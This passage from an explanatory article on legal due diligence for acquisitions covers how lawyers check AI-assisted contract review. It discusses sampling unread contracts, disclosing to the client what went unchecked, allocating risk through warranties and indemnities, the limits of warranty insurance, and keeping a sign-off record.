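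The ranking should come from the company's sales records and from people who know the business. A tool that misread a contract's value in its summary could also leave that contract off the list to be read. Fasken similarly recommends that people decide priority and materiality, because AI can overstate the importance of an issue or miss an answer that deserves a follow-up.

Insurance claims also support spending more time on major contracts. In Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* (2026), a discussion among three insurers, a broker and two advisers, the underwriter Timothy Grosso says financial statements and assertions about material contracts or customers are the two main causes of paid losses. Brett Burgan, an adviser on the same panel, would give the most time and expertise to issues that could change the deal's economics, rather than examine everything in equal depth.

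Ranking can miss important contracts because people rank by what they already know. A ten-year exclusivity commitment in a minor supply contract could prevent the buyer from selling its own products in a whole country, but nobody would put that contract in the top 40 without reading it. The random sample gives the team a chance of finding such contracts, though only about 11 per cent for any one of them.

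### What are the choices when the hours run out?

The team can limit its check to the larger contracts. If only 200 of the 1,350 unflagged contracts are worth more than $50,000 a year, the lawyers could sample from those alone. A clean sample of 45 would then leave about 13 contracts that might hold a missed clause, instead of 90. The lawyers would learn nothing about the other 1,150, but the buyer may be content to ignore a $5,000 cleaning contract. The lawyers should agree the threshold with the client before they draw the sample, because otherwise they may adjust it to fit how much they have time to read.

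Asking for an extension is most useful to a team that has read very little. Ten more reviewer hours are enough to read 50 more contracts, which would lower the limit from 90 contracts to about 43 for a team with a sample of 45, but only from 28 to 21 for a team that has already read 145. The seller is more likely to grant a specific request, such as one extra day to read 50 named contracts, than a general one, especially if it uploaded some of the contracts late.

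The lawyers have to tell the client what they did not check. A useful statement would be that they opened 295 of the 1,500 contracts and that the buyer has only the AI's output for the other 1,205. "We conducted an AI-assisted review of all 1,500 contracts" is also true, but a director who reads it will probably imagine a more thorough review.

The buyer can also move some of the risk to the seller through a warranty, a statement of fact in the purchase agreement that, if false, gives the buyer a claim. Here, the seller could warrant that no contract outside an attached list allows the other party to terminate it because of the sale. This covers clauses nobody has found. It also gives the seller a reason to search its own contracts before signing, which may lengthen the list.

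Agreements usually cap the seller's liability for breach of warranty and set a deadline for claims, and the buyer has to prove its loss. Even a successful claim only compensates the buyer with money and doesn't bring back a lost customer.

An indemnity is a promise to pay for a specified loss. It suits a problem the buyer already suspects, such as ten flagged contracts that nobody had time to check. The parties can also put part of the price in an escrow account, held by a third party, to cover a claim. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) recommends specific warranties, indemnities and escrows when insurers won't cover risks from a company's own use of AI. These protections work much the same way for unread contracts.

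A lower price is simpler, but the two sides have to agree on what the risk is worth. If the buyer asks for compensation for 28 missed clauses, the seller will correctly reply that 28 is an upper limit and that none were found in the sample.

A closing condition lets the buyer refuse to complete the purchase until something has happened, such as the company's five largest customers consenting in writing. It gives the best protection for contracts the buyer can't do without, because the buyer hasn't yet paid. But it requires a gap between signing and closing, and the seller may prefer a bidder who doesn't ask for a condition. It also doesn't help with a clause nobody has found, because the buyer can't name the customer whose consent it needs.

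### Will an insurer cover what nobody read?

Buyers often insure against false warranties instead of relying on the seller to pay. North American lawyers call this representation and warranty insurance, and British and Australian lawyers call it warranty and indemnity (W&I) insurance. National Law Review's *Managing Representation & Warranty Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of mid-sized private deals in recent surveys used it.

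This insurance is a poor substitute for reading contracts because insurers generally cover what the buyer has investigated. David Seno, the broker on Financier Worldwide's panel, explains that underwriters match the cover for each warranty to the diligence done on it. Grosso warns buyers who run out of time to expect limits on their cover and not to rely on the policy to fill the gaps. Clifford Chance (2025) reports that insurers in Australia frequently exclude areas that the buyer has not investigated adequately.

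Seno and Grosso both describe conditional exclusions, which the insurer removes if the buyer satisfactorily completes the missing diligence after the policy begins. The team in the example could sign on time and read more of the 1,205 unopened contracts before closing. If it then found a harmful clause, the insurer would probably refuse to cover it, but the buyer would at least know about it.

Financier Worldwide's *How W&I insurance is reshaping deal dynamics* quotes a practitioner who has seen some insurers accept a brief review, or none, for some countries in a deal, and occasionally offer "blind spot" cover for documents the seller never disclosed. A buyer might get such terms for one small subsidiary abroad, but is less likely to get them for the contracts that produce most of the company's revenue.

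Marsh reports that W&I insurers generally accept the use of AI in diligence if lawyers review the output and stand behind the report. They will not support a purely AI-generated report, and any legal analysis, risk rating or recommendation needs a lawyer's input. Insurers also intend to ask more about who uses the AI and under what controls. Marsh sells advice on these policies, so it has an interest in presenting AI-assisted deals as insurable, but it also knows what insurers have recently agreed to.

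Marsh's example is a purchase of rental homes with about 10,000 tenancy agreements based on standard forms. Lawyers first read the templates, the AI then looked for departures from them, and insurers accepted a human check of 1 per cent of the agreements. If those 100 or so agreements were a random sample and contained no errors, the rule of three would still allow for errors in up to about 300 of the 10,000. That seems tolerable when each agreement is for one flat and the forms are nearly identical.

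A deal team shouldn't copy the 1 per cent. In a data room of 1,500 contracts, it would mean reading 15, and a clean sample of 15 leaves an upper limit of about 18 per cent. Unless the sample is a large share of the pile, the limit depends almost entirely on how many contracts people read. Commercial contracts that different people negotiated over many years also vary far more than tenancy agreements.

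A policy is most useful for mid-sized losses. Grosso puts the usual limit at 10 per cent of the purchase price, so if the buyer in the example pays $200 million, it has up to $20 million of cover. Losing a major customer could cost more than that. The insurer also doesn't pay the first part of a loss, called the retention. If the retention is $1 million, the insurer would pay nothing for the loss of a year's revenue from 28 small customers.

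Insurers and buyers can also disagree about what the buyer already knew. A Mondaq article on W&I disputes cites *Finsbury Foods v Axis*, a 2023 English case that dealt partly with whether a buyer had "actual knowledge" of a problem. The same question could arise if an AI tool flagged a clause in a report that sat unread in the deal file. The answer would depend on how the policy defines knowledge, so the buyer's lawyers should check that definition before they store 120 unchecked flags.

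### What belongs in the sign-off record?

The team should finish by writing a short record of what each person read, which source they compared it with and what they left unchecked. A Mondaq article on AI in diligence argues that AI makes it more important to be able to trace each conclusion to its basis. More practically, Burgan says that buyers who make a claim after closing need their diligence findings and their records of how they dealt with known risks.

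Reviewers should write down the clause number they relied on, or the sections they searched when they found nothing, instead of ticking a box. They should do this as they finish each contract, because by the next morning few people can remember which of 145 contracts they read properly.

The team should also record the AI tool's version, the instructions it received and the time the team copied the data room. The record then makes clear that the review did not cover a side letter that arrived an hour later. The record for the 60-hour example could fit on one page, and the lawyers could copy its last column into the memo to the board.

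| Contracts | What the team read | Reviewer | Source | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 most valuable | Full text, with any amendments in the same folder | Two senior associates | Data room copy, Tuesday 6 p.m. | Amendments in other folders or not yet uploaded |
| 110 other flagged | The flagged clause and the definitions it uses; 20 flags rejected | Three associates | Same copy | The rest of each contract; no second reading of the rejected flags |
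| 145 unflagged, chosen at random | Sections on termination, assignment and ownership; no missed clause found | The same three associates | Same copy | The rest of each contract |
| 1,205 other unflagged | Nothing | Nobody | AI output only | Everything; up to about 28 contracts in the unflagged pile could hold a missed clause, or 35 if reviewers catch 80 per cent |
| Uploaded after Tuesday 6 p.m. | Nothing | Nobody | None | Everything |
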